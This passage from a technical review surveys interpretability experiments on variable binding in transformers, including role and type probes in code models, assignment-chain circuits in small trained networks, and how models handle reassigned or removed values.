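However, a program finds `jose.home` by its exact name, regardless of whether another field has a similar meaning. In the models, relations with similar meanings were close together on the grid, so "works as" was nearer to "serves as" than to "hates being". The grid also changed with the subject, and directions fitted to one subject often predicted the indices poorly in another until the researchers added a correction vector to each activation. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, because they calculated a separate vector for each cell, and choosing the right vector requires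 already knowing the cell. In some cases the correction vector alone predicted the indices better than the uncorrected activation did.

Within each subject, all four relations take the same type of value. This makes the evidence for fields convincing, because the models can't use type to tell a birthplace from a home. But it also means the experiments don't show whether a field would accept only values of a particular type.

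### How a program uses a variable

Source code is a more natural place to look for types. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, studied a related property, the variable's role. Jorma Sajaniemi, who worked on the psychology of programming, had identified eleven roles that describe how a variable's value changes while a program runs. This short program contains six of them:

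```
limit = 4
total = 0
best  = 0
seen  = False
for i in range(limit):
    x = read()
    total = total + x
    best  = max(best, x)
    if x < 0: seen = True
```

Variables of the same type can have different roles. If `read()` returns whole numbers, every variable except `seen` is an integer, but `limit` is a fixed value, `i` is a stepper that runs through a predictable sequence, `x` is a most-recent holder, `total` is a gatherer, and `best` is a most-wanted holder. Variables with the same role can also have different types, since a most-wanted holder could keep the highest score or the user who achieved it. The Boolean `seen` is a one-way flag, which changes at most once. The other five roles are walker, follower, temporary, container and organizer.

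Vasson and colleagues wrote rules that assign roles to variables by analysing a program's structure without running it. Across 126,926 files in five languages, the rules assigned a role to about 1.7 million variables. A human annotator checked a sample of 660, chosen to include rare roles. In this sample, 86 per cent of the roles the rules assigned were correct, and the rules found 68 per cent of the roles the annotator had found.

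Linear probes detected the roles of variables in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Given one variable with a given role and one without it, the probes scored the first higher about 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested sparse autoencoders, which represent an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The best single feature for each role scored the correct variable higher only 72 to 78 per cent of the time.

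A probe might succeed by relying on familiar names or phrases, so Vasson and colleagues changed the code in two ways. Giving the variable a neutral name reduced the score by less than two percentage points. In 1,698 other cases, they removed the variable's role, for instance by replacing a running total with a simple assignment. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a classifier that used only the text of the code. But the probes still assigned the old role to about 70 per cent of the edited variables.

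The probes were close to chance on activations read at the variable's name in the edited statement, because the expression that determines the role often comes later. The main results come from activations read at an extra mention of the variable, which the researchers inserted after the statement.

Steering (adding or removing a feature's direction while the model writes code) gave little evidence that the models use these features to control roles. Removing a feature in Gemma 3 12B eliminated the intended role in 131 of 187 cases, but only 15 of the resulting programs passed their tests. Role changes that left the program working were not clearly more common than with random directions.

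These results provide less evidence about types than they appear to. The rules require a one-way flag to start with a Boolean value, a gatherer to be numeric, and a container or organizer to be a collection, so a probe could identify some roles partly by type. One feature that Vasson and colleagues selected for one-way flags was already labeled "boolean data types".

### Types in code models

In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) probed two older code models, CodeLlama-7B and SantaCoder, directly for types. Each program defines two functions that accept different types, assigns a value to a variable, and calls one of the functions on it, with the function's name left out. For example, if `n = 30328` and one function adds 1 to its input while the other measures the length of a list, the right choice is the function that adds 1.

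The researchers trained one probe at the gap to predict which of eight types the variable has, and another to predict which function fits. The table gives each probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe trained on random labels, in percentage points. The maximum is about 87.5 for types and 50 for functions. The "misleading" columns come from programs where variables had names such as `var_float` but held values of another type.

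| Language and prediction | CodeLlama | CodeLlama, misleading | SantaCoder | SantaCoder, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, type of variable | 87 | 74 | 87 | 71 |
| Python without type labels, type of variable | 84 | 61 | 85 | 76 |
| Java, function that fits | 50 | 43 | 47 | 37 |
| Python without type labels, function that fits | 12 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Probes can easily read a variable's type from the activations even when the code never states it, and misleading names only partly obscure it. In Java, where functions declare the types they accept, probes can also read which function fits. In Python without type labels, they almost completely fail at this. The activations there contain the value's type, but little that a linear probe can use to match the value with an operation that accepts that type. This matching is closer to what a type checker does than reading the type alone.

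Gorgone and Carcassi note that probes cannot show whether a model uses the types. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, had tested this by intervention in the 1B and 7B versions of StarCoderBase. They gave the model a real Python or TypeScript file with one type annotation missing, which it had to fill in. For example, if a function checks whether its input `s` equals its own reverse, the missing annotation for `s` is `str`, a string.

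They started with files on which the model was right, then made edits that should not affect the answer, such as renaming a variable throughout, until the model got it wrong. In one case, changing `config` to `__tmp0` made the model answer `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`, the right answer. They discarded files on which no edit worked, so the experiment shows that renaming can mislead the model but not how often it does.

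To repair the errors, they calculated a steering vector for each layer $\ell$:

$$t_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-)\in D}\big(A_\ell(x^+) - A_\ell(x^-)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a set of pairs, each with an original file $x^+$ and its edited version $x^-$, and $A_\ell$ is the activation at the last token. The vector is the average difference in this activation between files the model got right and files it got wrong. They added it to the last token's activation on edited files from other programs. The table shows how often this restored the right type in the 1B model, which had scored zero on these files by construction.

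| Edit | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Other annotations removed | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Variables renamed | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| All of these | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Vectors from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python files with renamed types, at 0.85. Since each vector is an average over many types, it can't contain the answer for a particular variable. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that it steers the model back to the task of predicting types, after the edits to the file had steered it away. If so, the information about which type was right must still have been available after the edits, and the model must have used it once it returned to the task. This is reasonable evidence that type information affects the output, although the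 experiment never changed one variable's type from `str` to `int` to see whether the answer changed to match.

The evidence is much weaker for renamed variables, where steering the 1B model barely beat a random vector. The gap was wider in the 7B model, where steering scored 0.20 against the random vector's 0.11 in Python, and 0.26 against 0.09 in TypeScript. One explanation is that the model had been relying on the old name, as a reader might guess that `n` is a number. Renaming the variable would then remove evidence that no general vector could restore. In the reference program, by contrast, renaming `bob` on every line does not change its type.

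### Values of the wrong type

A model that knows a variable's type might still accept a value that doesn't match it. Code written by models suggests that they don't reliably avoid such mismatches. Gorgone and Carcassi cite a finding that type errors made up nearly 94 per cent of compilation errors in model-generated TypeScript, though this doesn't show how many programs had one. They also describe type-constrained decoding, in which a program outside the model enforces the language's type rules and rejects mismatched values while the model writes.

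Binding experiments could test rejection more directly, but their design usually prevents type errors. Researchers draw the entities from one set of words and the attributes from another, so every attribute is of the expected type. *Legible Failures* (2026), for example, pairs eight nouns with eight action words and scores only which of 25 action words the model rates highest, so the score would be unaffected if the model's first choice were a noun. The cell experiments include one partial exception, a set of texts in which both entities and attributes are people's names. But a name is the right type of value for a spouse or a boss, so these texts contain no type errors either.

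A brief search found no experiment that binds a value of the wrong type and examines what the model does with it, so the third test remains open. The available evidence suggests that binding is untyped. Feng and Steinhardt define the binding ID as independent of the values it joins, and the tags they estimated from texts about fruit also worked for countries.

An activation swap could settle the question. One text would list people with countries, such as "Alice: France. Bob: Thailand.", under a heading that says each person has a country. A second would list other people with fruit, starting with "Dora: apple." The experimenter would copy the activation at "apple" over the one at "France", freeze the later positions, and then ask about the list in both directions, from person to item and from item to person. The model should be free to answer with any word.

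A model might bind the apple to Alice and still not output "apple" because it is biased toward answering with a country. Wu and colleagues' small model learned a similar bias early in training, when it began to answer every question with a number. Asking who has the apple helps distinguish such a bias from a type check, because the answer is a person.

| Question after the swap | Untyped binding | Untyped binding, but the model prefers to answer with countries | Binding that rejects the wrong type |
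|---|---|---|---|
| What is listed with Alice? | apple | a country, perhaps Thailand | no value |
| Who is listed with the apple? | Alice | Alice | nobody |
| What is listed with Bob? | Thailand | Thailand | Thailand |

This swap would miss a check that happens when the model first stores a value, because "apple" would already have its tag from the fruit list, where it belongs. Testing for such a check requires a text that contains the error, such as "Alice: France. Bob: apple." The experimenter would copy the activation at "apple" from this text into second place in an ordinary list of fruit. The model should then assign the apple to the second person in that list if it had tagged the apple as usual, or to nobody if a check had prevented the tagging.

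Both versions need a control for the change of subject. In the cell experiments, the directions carrying the indices shifted from one subject to another, so copying an apple from a fruit list into a country list might fail for that reason alone. Copying a country from a text on a different subject, such as where a company exports its radios, would show how much of the failure is due to the shift. The result would be evidence of a type check only if copying the apple failed more often than copying the country.

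## Small transformers trained to run assignment programs

If a large pretrained model failed to bind an apple to Alice, the cause could be anywhere in its training text, which is too large to search by hand. Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch choose every example it sees, so they can leave out particular combinations and test whether the network still handles them. They can also save copies of the network during training to find out what it learned first.

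The drawback of training a small transformer on assignment programs is that it learns only what those programs require. Its mechanism shows one way a transformer can bind variables, but a model trained on ordinary text has to learn much more and may bind them differently.

### Chains of assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on programs of 17 lines. Each of the first 16 lines assigns a digit or another variable to a variable with a one-letter name, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. The answer is one to four assignments away. Here is a shortened program built around a chain from one of their examples:

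```
1  k = 3
2  m = k
3  b = 8
4  q = b
5  z = q
6  #z:
```

The last line queries `z`. Line 5 sets `z` to `q`, line 4 sets `q` to `b`, and line 3 sets `b` to 8, so the answer is 8. Lines 1 and 2 form a distractor chain that ends in 3, so a network that just picked a digit from the program would sometimes answer 3. A distractor can also branch off the queried chain, as the line `c = q` would.

The first line of each program assigned a digit. Each later line had a 30 per cent chance of assigning a digit, and otherwise assigned an earlier variable. With simpler ways of generating programs, networks had found shortcuts, such as giving the value of the longest chain of assignments. The researchers therefore made a chain's chance of growing proportional to the cube of its length, so that most programs contained several long chains. They generated 500,000 programs, used 450,000 for training, and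 kept 49,000 for testing. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and was trained only on these programs.

It learned the task in three phases.

| Training steps | Test accuracy | What the network had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Give the digit on line 1, or sometimes the one on line 2 |
| 14,000 to 105,400 | rising to over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

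Accuracy was misleading in the second phase. The network was more accurate on long chains than on direct assignments, although it could not yet follow a chain at all. Long chains tend to start near the top of a program, so the digit on line 1 is often the right answer for them, and the network was right more than 90 per cent of the time when the answer was on line 1.

Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. In another run, Wu and colleagues removed a tenth of the possible variable-digit pairs (assignments like `b = 8`) from the training programs. The network learned the task about as well, so it had not just memorised pairs.

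### How the digit reaches the query

To see how the trained network gets from `z` to 8, the researchers made a second version of each program, changing only the digit at the end of the queried chain, for instance to `b = 5`. They copied activations from this version into the original run, one token and one layer at a time, to find where this changed the answer to 5.

They also swapped the outputs of individual attention heads, using programs whose answer came after line 2. In the example, the digit takes this route (head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6):

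1. Head 6.5, with some help from head 7.7, copies the 8 from line 3 to the "b" on line 4.
2. Heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 copy it to the "q" on line 5, and from there to the "z" in the query.
3. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 copy it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer.

The network moves the digit forward, from each assignment to the next one that uses it. Python also passes the value on as soon as it runs `q = b`. A person would probably work backward from the query to the digit.

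This is the most direct evidence so far for the second test, because the links in the chain are names, as in `carol : Country = bob`. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests the network reuses one lookup operation instead of learning a separate one for each step.

The evidence is weaker for longer chains. In programs with four hops, the swaps traced the digit only as far as the second assignment in the chain, although the network still answered correctly. One possible reason is that later tokens hold a pointer to the digit instead of the digit itself. Changing 8 to 5 would leave such a pointer unchanged, so this kind of swap could not detect it.

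The network also did well on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer wasn't on the first two lines. It has only 12 layers, so it can't have followed 13 hops by copying the digit one hop per layer. It may have skipped hops by having each token copy a pointer from a token whose own pointer had already moved further back. Programs with long chains may also have been easier because they had less room for distractors. If they had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three other lines.

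### Separate directions for names and digits

The first test requires a way to change a variable's value without changing its name. Wu and colleagues looked for names and digits in the activations at the last token of each assignment. At the "b" in `q = b`, the activation should contain both `q`, the variable being assigned, and 8, its value.

They reduced each activation from 512 numbers to 256 using principal component analysis, then trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the variable on the left. A penalty made each classifier rely on as few directions as possible. The digit classifier used 10 directions and the variable classifier used 26.

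Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect 92.17 per cent of the time, and swapping only the variable directions did so 87.08 per cent of the time. The network therefore does fairly well on the first test, although a program would replace a value every time. The method is linear, and the researchers chose each direction by what it predicted about the text, without using the network's answers, so the objection that a flexible enough map can find any program in any network is weak here.

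### Is the residual stream an addressable memory?

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network learned to use its residual stream as an addressable memory. On this reading, the last token of each assignment is a memory location. The variable directions hold the address and the digit directions hold the contents. An attention head finds the location by its address and copies the contents.

This describes the route from line 3 well, but not what happens when the answer is on line 1. In that case, if the program has two or more hops, the digit goes to the final colon at layer 1 without passing along the chain. In programs with one hop, it seems to take both routes. The shortcut from the second phase is still there, and the general mechanism overrides it only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. But the shortcut for line 2 stopped having much effect as training went on.

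Swaps at the colon in layer 2 show how much the network relies on the line 1 shortcut. When the researchers changed the digit there but left the assignments alone, the answer changed with it in more than 80 per cent of programs whose answer was on line 1. Following the chain would still have given the original digit, so the general mechanism usually didn't correct the altered shortcut in these programs.

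This doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary test programs, but it does when the program length changes. The researchers tested programs with 2 to 25 lines. The network stayed accurate when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. This counts against the network on the fifth test, exact retrieval.

A more accurate description would be an addressable memory with a default answer. One could test this by asking for the value of a letter that the program never assigns. Nothing in the memory would match, so the network should give the digit on line 1 if the description is right. Wu and colleagues do not report trying this.

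The researchers also tested whether the network keeps a full table of current values. They trained probes to predict, at the end of each line, the value of each of the 26 possible variables, or that it had no value yet. Even in the best layer, the probes got only 31 per cent of the assigned values right and recovered the whole table 9 per cent of the time. They suggest that the network tracks only the relevant bindings.

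That can't be right if "relevant" means the chain leading to the query, because the query is on the last line and earlier tokens cannot read later ones. When the network processes `m = k`, it has no information about whether the query will be `m` or `z`, so it has to prepare for both. More likely, each value stays at its own assignment and no single token collects them all. This is compatible with an addressable memory, since no single cell in a computer's memory contains the contents of all the others.

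### Each variable seems to receive only one value

None of the example programs in the paper assigns a variable twice. The published grammar allows reassignment, and the description of how the researchers generated programs doesn't rule it out, but they probably didn't include it. If each of the 16 lines had assigned a value to a randomly chosen letter, only about one program in 400 would have had no repeats. Nearly every program would then have needed a rule about which assignment counts, and Wu and colleagues don't mention one. They also describe each program as a graph that can be traced by following assignments from variable to variable, and the path would be ambiguous if a variable had two assignments.

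If a program assigns each variable only once, the network can find the value of `q` by looking for the only line that starts with `q`, and never has to choose the latest of several. The variables are then more like definitions in mathematics than places whose contents can change, so near-perfect accuracy doesn't show whether the network would pass the fourth test, which requires a new value to replace an old one.

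The forward route would still help with one part of that problem. Suppose a program reads `b = 8`, `q = b`, `b = 3`, and then asks for `q`. The right answer is 8, because changing `b` later does not change `q`. The token "b" in `q = b` can only attend to earlier tokens, so it could copy 8 but not 3. A query about `b` itself would be harder, because both assignments to `b` would match.

### A smaller network that also adds

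Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a network small enough that they could trace through its weights how it looks up a variable's value. It has two layers with one attention head each, and must add two numbers, either of which may be written as a variable. A typical problem assigns 1 to `c`, 17 to `b` and 42 to `a`, and the network must then compute `b` + 19, which is 36. The task uses 12 variables and addition modulo 59, so sums start again from 0 at 59.

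The network finds the value of `b` in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number copies the name just before it, so 17 now carries the name `b`. The equals sign at the end copies the two terms of the sum, so it also carries `b`.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number that carries a matching name, and copies 17.

The second layer's MLP then adds the numbers. It receives nearly the same activation whether the problem contains `b` or the number 17. Similarly, a program's instruction for adding two numbers doesn't depend on whether they came from variables.

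The network also solved 99.6 per cent of problems in which a variable appeared in a place in the sum where it had never appeared during training. It learned to do this after it learned the lookup itself. It learned addition first, and its accuracy on problems with variables then rose steeply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. But until about step 15,000 it kept failing when `b` was the second term, a combination missing from its training data. In a second run, it had the same trouble with `k` as the first term. Unlike a program, which can read every variable if it can read one, this network had to learn to handle an individual name in a new place.

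Exoo and colleagues also explain mathematically why training produces a lookup by name. They consider a simplified network that can already add and copy names, and calculate how one training step changes the second layer's attention. Let $u_v$ be the vector for a copied name $v$, and $p$ the vector for the position of the equals sign. With enough numbers and positions compared with variables, the largest part of the change is proportional to

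$$\sum_v u_v\,(u_v + p)^\top.$$

If all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, this adds 2 to the attention score for a number with the matching name, 1 for a number with another name, and 0 for a token with no name. Repeated steps would widen the gap between the right number and the rest. The calculation shows how ordinary training can produce a lookup, but it starts with the rest of the network already in place. The analysis of the trained network is based mainly on a single run, and the task never requires more than one hop.

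### Variables as roles in a pattern

Both of these networks trained on explicit assignments, which are rare in ordinary text. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for variables in the pretrained model Llama3-70B using two word patterns, ABA ("cup sky cup") and ABB ("cup sky sky"). Each prompt contains two examples of one pattern, then the first two words of a third example, such as "dog ink". The correct next word is "dog" for ABA and "ink" for ABB. The model was right 95 per cent of the time with randomly chosen words.

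The researchers found three kinds of attention head:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words in an example and record whether its third word plays role A or role B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the examples to predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, fetch the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

The main evidence comes from swaps between examples such as "cup sky cup" and "sky cup cup". The third word is "cup" in both, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the output of symbol abstraction heads at that word shifted the model's answer from "dog" towards "ink". The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers removed the most influential heads of each kind. Removing the least influential heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost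 all the heads were gone.

Yang and colleagues compare the last stage to dereferencing because it goes from a role to the word that currently fills it. The roles are like the parameters of a function that takes two words and returns one of them. Each example is a separate call with new words for A and B. But parameter names never appear in the text, and a role never leads to another role, so the results show only a single lookup. The outputs of the first two kinds of head also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles were not completely abstract.

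### What makes a network learn roles

Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on a similar task to see when such roles appear (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). Most of the networks used the 12-layer GPT-2 Small design. Their input was one complete example and the first two words of another.

To test whether a network had learned abstract roles, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the third word over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. In new examples, they subtracted one average from the activations and added the other. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer for the other pattern. They varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate once accuracy reached 95 per cent, or at the end of training for networks that never generalised.

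| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Number of different words | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Share of words restricted to one role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |

The networks trained on 200 examples failed on new ones, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The networks trained on 100 words are more informative, because they completed new examples correctly while hardly responding to the change of role. Li and Webb think these networks relied on simpler statistics of the words. They may instead have compared the words at a position other than the third word, which this test would miss.

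With much longer training, networks that saw only 50 or 100 words also developed high flip rates. Like the network that ran assignment programs, they learned a workable method first and a general one later.

Li and Webb conclude that varied data matter more than the network's design. They removed several features of the transformer that might help it represent variables, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. Even a plain MLP, which has no attention, reached 100 per cent. But network size did matter when there were only 50 words. When accuracy first levelled off, a two-layer transformer already had a flip rate of 96 per cent, while the usual 12-layer one had a rate of 0.

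These networks also differ from Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the symbolic induction heads or the retrieval heads that Yang and colleagues compare to dereferencing. Instead, they rotated the activation at the last word so that the right word ended up in the directions that determine the answer. So how a small network looks up a value doesn't reliably show how a large one does, even on nearly the same task.

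### Exchanging tags in small networks

Li and Webb also trained networks on a binding task with two entities and two attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network should answer "tall". The actual entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens in new combinations.

Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged tags at the names and countries in the list. Here the researchers exchanged them at the name in the question. They averaged the activations at that name over questions about the first pair, did the same for the second pair, and replaced one average with the other. They estimated the averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half. The test shows that the tags work for entities not used to estimate them. It does not show that they work for entirely new words, because the network may have seen the second half in training.

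After the exchange, both the transformer and an MLP gave the other entity's attribute every time. The exchange worked 23 per cent of the time with a vocabulary of only five tokens, but nearly always with larger vocabularies. This is a good result on the first test, in that the exchange can redirect a name to another value while leaving both values in place.

A further swap indicates what the tags represent. The texts "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" have the same answer, "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other. The researchers copied the outputs of individual heads at the final "Alice" from the first text into the second. For two heads in the first layer, this moved the answer towards "tall", the attribute in the second text's first pair, so these heads had passed on Alice's place in the list, not her name. With only two pairs,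 however, an abstract tag and a list position again predict the same answer. The MLP needs an abstract tag even less, because it receives each word of the list through a separate, fixed set of inputs.

### Digits, letters and declared types

The assignment programs provide little evidence on the third test. The network's early tendency to answer with digits is a bias in its output, not a type check. It later developed separate directions for digits and variable names, but its training programs contained no line such as `b = #`, and Wu and colleagues did not test it on one.

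The experiments on restricted words come closer to showing a type check. In some of Li and Webb's binding data, tokens could serve only as entities or only as attributes, much as "Alice" is always a person and "France" always a country. When every token was restricted in this way, the tag exchange worked only 44 per cent of the time. Their description of the method implies that they tested these networks with the two sets of tokens reversed, so that former attributes took the place of entities. If so, the binding mechanism was sensitive to the kind of token it received. This sensitivity still differs from a type check, which would reject only the offending value.

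In the pattern task, networks trained on 100 words, each restricted to role A or role B, failed when the researchers reversed the roles. Networks trained on a larger vocabulary with the same restriction completed the reversed patterns correctly. A type check would have prevented them from using words in roles those words had never had in training.

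## Reassigned values: experiments on updating a binding

The fourth test, in which a new assignment replaces the old one, applies only to variables that receive more than one value. The test is hard for a transformer because it can't erase the old value. As *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out, standard attention has no mechanism for excluding stored tokens, so every one of them takes part in every attention computation. A model can give an outdated token very little attention, but it has to identify the token as outdated each time it answers.

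A short program shows the difficulty:

```
1  x = 5
2  y = 2
3  x = 9
4  print(x)
```

The answer is 9. Suppose a network finds values as the small network of Exoo and colleagues does, by having each number copy the name in front of it. Then 5 and 9 both carry the name `x` and match the query equally well, so the network needs some information about order to prefer the 9. Several things could go wrong:

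| Query | Wrong answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| `x` | 5 | Right variable, old value |
| `x` | 2 | Confusion of `x` with `y` |
| `x` | 8 | A guess, since 8 is not in the program |
| `y` | 9 | The update to `x` has affected `y` |

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call the first of these errors stale binding.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Much of the work on updates builds on a benchmark that Kim and Schuster published in 2023, in which sentences describe objects being put into boxes, removed, or moved from one box to another. Early evaluations showed that pretrained transformers had a limited ability to follow several such changes.

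*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) adapts this benchmark to study a single swap. In the paper's example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. An instruction to swap the items in Box S and Box R is followed by the question of what Box R contains, and the correct answer is the sock.

A model could compute the new contents of every box as soon as it reads the swap, or it could keep the original bindings and apply the swap only when it answers. If the three pairs have binding IDs 0, 1 and 2, the second method needs only a rule that exchanges 0 and 1. To answer a question about Box R, which has ID 0, the model would change the ID to 1 and retrieve the object with that ID.

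Activation swaps supported the second method. Information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the answer, without passing through the boxes in the swap sentence. Copying activations at the full stop after the swap sentence affected only the box in question, while copying them at the final colon, where the model answers, had a stronger effect for all three boxes. Probes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* also support this method. At the last token in CodeLlama-13B, they correctly detected whether an object was in the box in question almost 90 per cent of the time, but for objects in the text they identified the right box less than 30 per cent of the time.

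Oh and Demberg traced the swap through five groups of attention heads:

1. Binding anchors write the identity of the target box into the residual stream.
2. Swap position transmitters carry this information along the swap sentence.
3. Position updaters use it to attend to the box that the swap points to.
4. Dereferencers read the resulting binding at the final colon.
5. Answer retrievers use that binding to attend to the right object and raise its score.

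They then averaged out all the other heads and measured how often the circuit gave the right object the highest score of the three.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit alone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

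The final circuit in Gemma2-9B contained no binding anchors. Oh and Demberg suggest that the information the anchors would supply is already in the residual stream, or that other heads carry it.

To test what the dereferencers do, the researchers copied only their attention patterns from a second text, in which the answer was the first object in the list instead of the second. This raised the score of "rabbit", the first object in the original text, by 6.79 in Gemma2-9B. When the second text differed only in its objects, copying the patterns raised the score of the new object by 0.26. These heads therefore select a place in the list, like the pointers in the lookbacks described earlier.

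The heads may do this by matching binding IDs, but that is less certain. To test it, the researchers shifted the ID in the heads' query vectors, key vectors, or both. If the heads match IDs, either shift alone should redirect their attention, and the two together should cancel out. The table shows how often the heads' most attended token changed from the original pair to the other one.

| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
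|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Only Gemma2-9B clearly behaved as predicted. In Gemma3-12B, the shifts had little more effect than random ones, and in the Llama models, only the keys mattered.

So the swap leaves the old binding in place and makes retrieval bypass it. However, a swap is an unusual update, because the rabbit and the sock both remain valid answers and only change owners. An assignment like `x = 9` instead introduces a new value and makes the old one wrong.

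### Removing an object

Removing an item makes the old value wrong without supplying a new one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that models handle removal by suppression. When CodeLlama-13B processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", it stores a signal at the word "jar" that later makes the jar a less likely answer. A probe could also detect the removal, and which box it applied to, at the box's label. Erasing the signal at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing the information at the label did not.

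The model therefore suppresses the jar everywhere, whichever box it came from. This causes no errors in the original benchmark, where each object is in only one box. The researchers predicted that it would cause errors in three other situations and tested 300 texts for each. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as removed.

| Text | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
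|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark corrected 59 to 74 per cent of the failures in the first two situations, but only 24 per cent of CodeLlama's failures with the peach, where the model also has to track the order of the two instructions. In a program, such a failure would be like clearing `x` when it holds 5 and finding that `y` can no longer return 5 either.

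### Old and new values in competition

An ordinary reassignment gives the model both an old value and a new one to choose from. Guo and colleagues repeatedly reassigned one variable and used unrelated lines to keep the text the same length. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect when there were no reassignments, but got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters tolerated more reassignments. They answered correctly on every text of the same length without reassignments, but made errors when there were 64 old values.

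The new value is usually still available when this happens. In another task, users changed their stated preferences about food, music or learning. When the models wrongly gave an old preference, a probe of the last layer assigned the current one, out of 21 candidates, an average probability of 85 per cent for Qwen and 82 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. With shuffled labels, these probabilities fell to between 3 and 6 per cent.

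When a model answers with a variable's old value instead of its current one, the error seems to arise in attention. Guo and colleagues found that the share of Qwen's attention going to old assignments, rather than current ones, was 19 percentage points higher when it answered wrongly. They then made matching texts in which the earlier lines assigned the same values to other variables, so that the queried variable had only its current value. Copying the key vectors of the old values from these texts into the failed runs closed 49 per cent of the gap in scores between failure and success, while copying the key vector of the current value made the error worse. The error therefore comes from how strongly the old values match the query.

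A simple calculation shows why many old values are worse than one. Suppose a model copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. If the current value has score $s_c$, each of $k$ old values has score $s_o$, and $T$ sets how sharply attention separates scores, then

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-(s_c-s_o)/T}}.$$

If, for illustration, $s_c - s_o = 3T$, the model gives the current value 95 per cent of the time against one old value, 83 per cent against four, 50 per cent against 20 and 24 per cent against 64. The current value always has the highest score, but the old values together can be more likely than it is. Guo and colleagues give this explanation for a one-layer transformer and also show how token positions affect the scores.

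Later text can also undo an update that first succeeded. In the small model Pythia-160M, replacing the key at the update with one from a successful run corrected 93 per cent of failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 9 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first. Even a remark that an old preference no longer applies can make a model more likely to give the old answer, whereas the same remark in a program would be a comment and would have no effect wherever it was placed. Moving such a remark closer to the question raised the rate of old answers from 15 to 37 per cent in Qwen, though GPT-4o gave none in either case.

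Guo and colleagues fixed most answers that gave an old value, in several model families, without retraining. They redirected attention towards the current value, adjusting the change to each text, and preserved nearly all the answers that were already right.

### Hundreds of updates to the same name

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, measured how this competition grows. They borrowed the idea of proactive interference from psychology, where earlier learning gets in the way of recalling something newer. Their texts list values for up to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat". Each category receives between 3 and 400 successive values, mixed with those of other categories, and the model must give the last value of each.

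Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 10 to 20 updates lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. Larger models declined more slowly. The calculation above gives a similar curve over its middle range, so competition for attention is a plausible cause, although Wang and Sun did not examine the models' activations.

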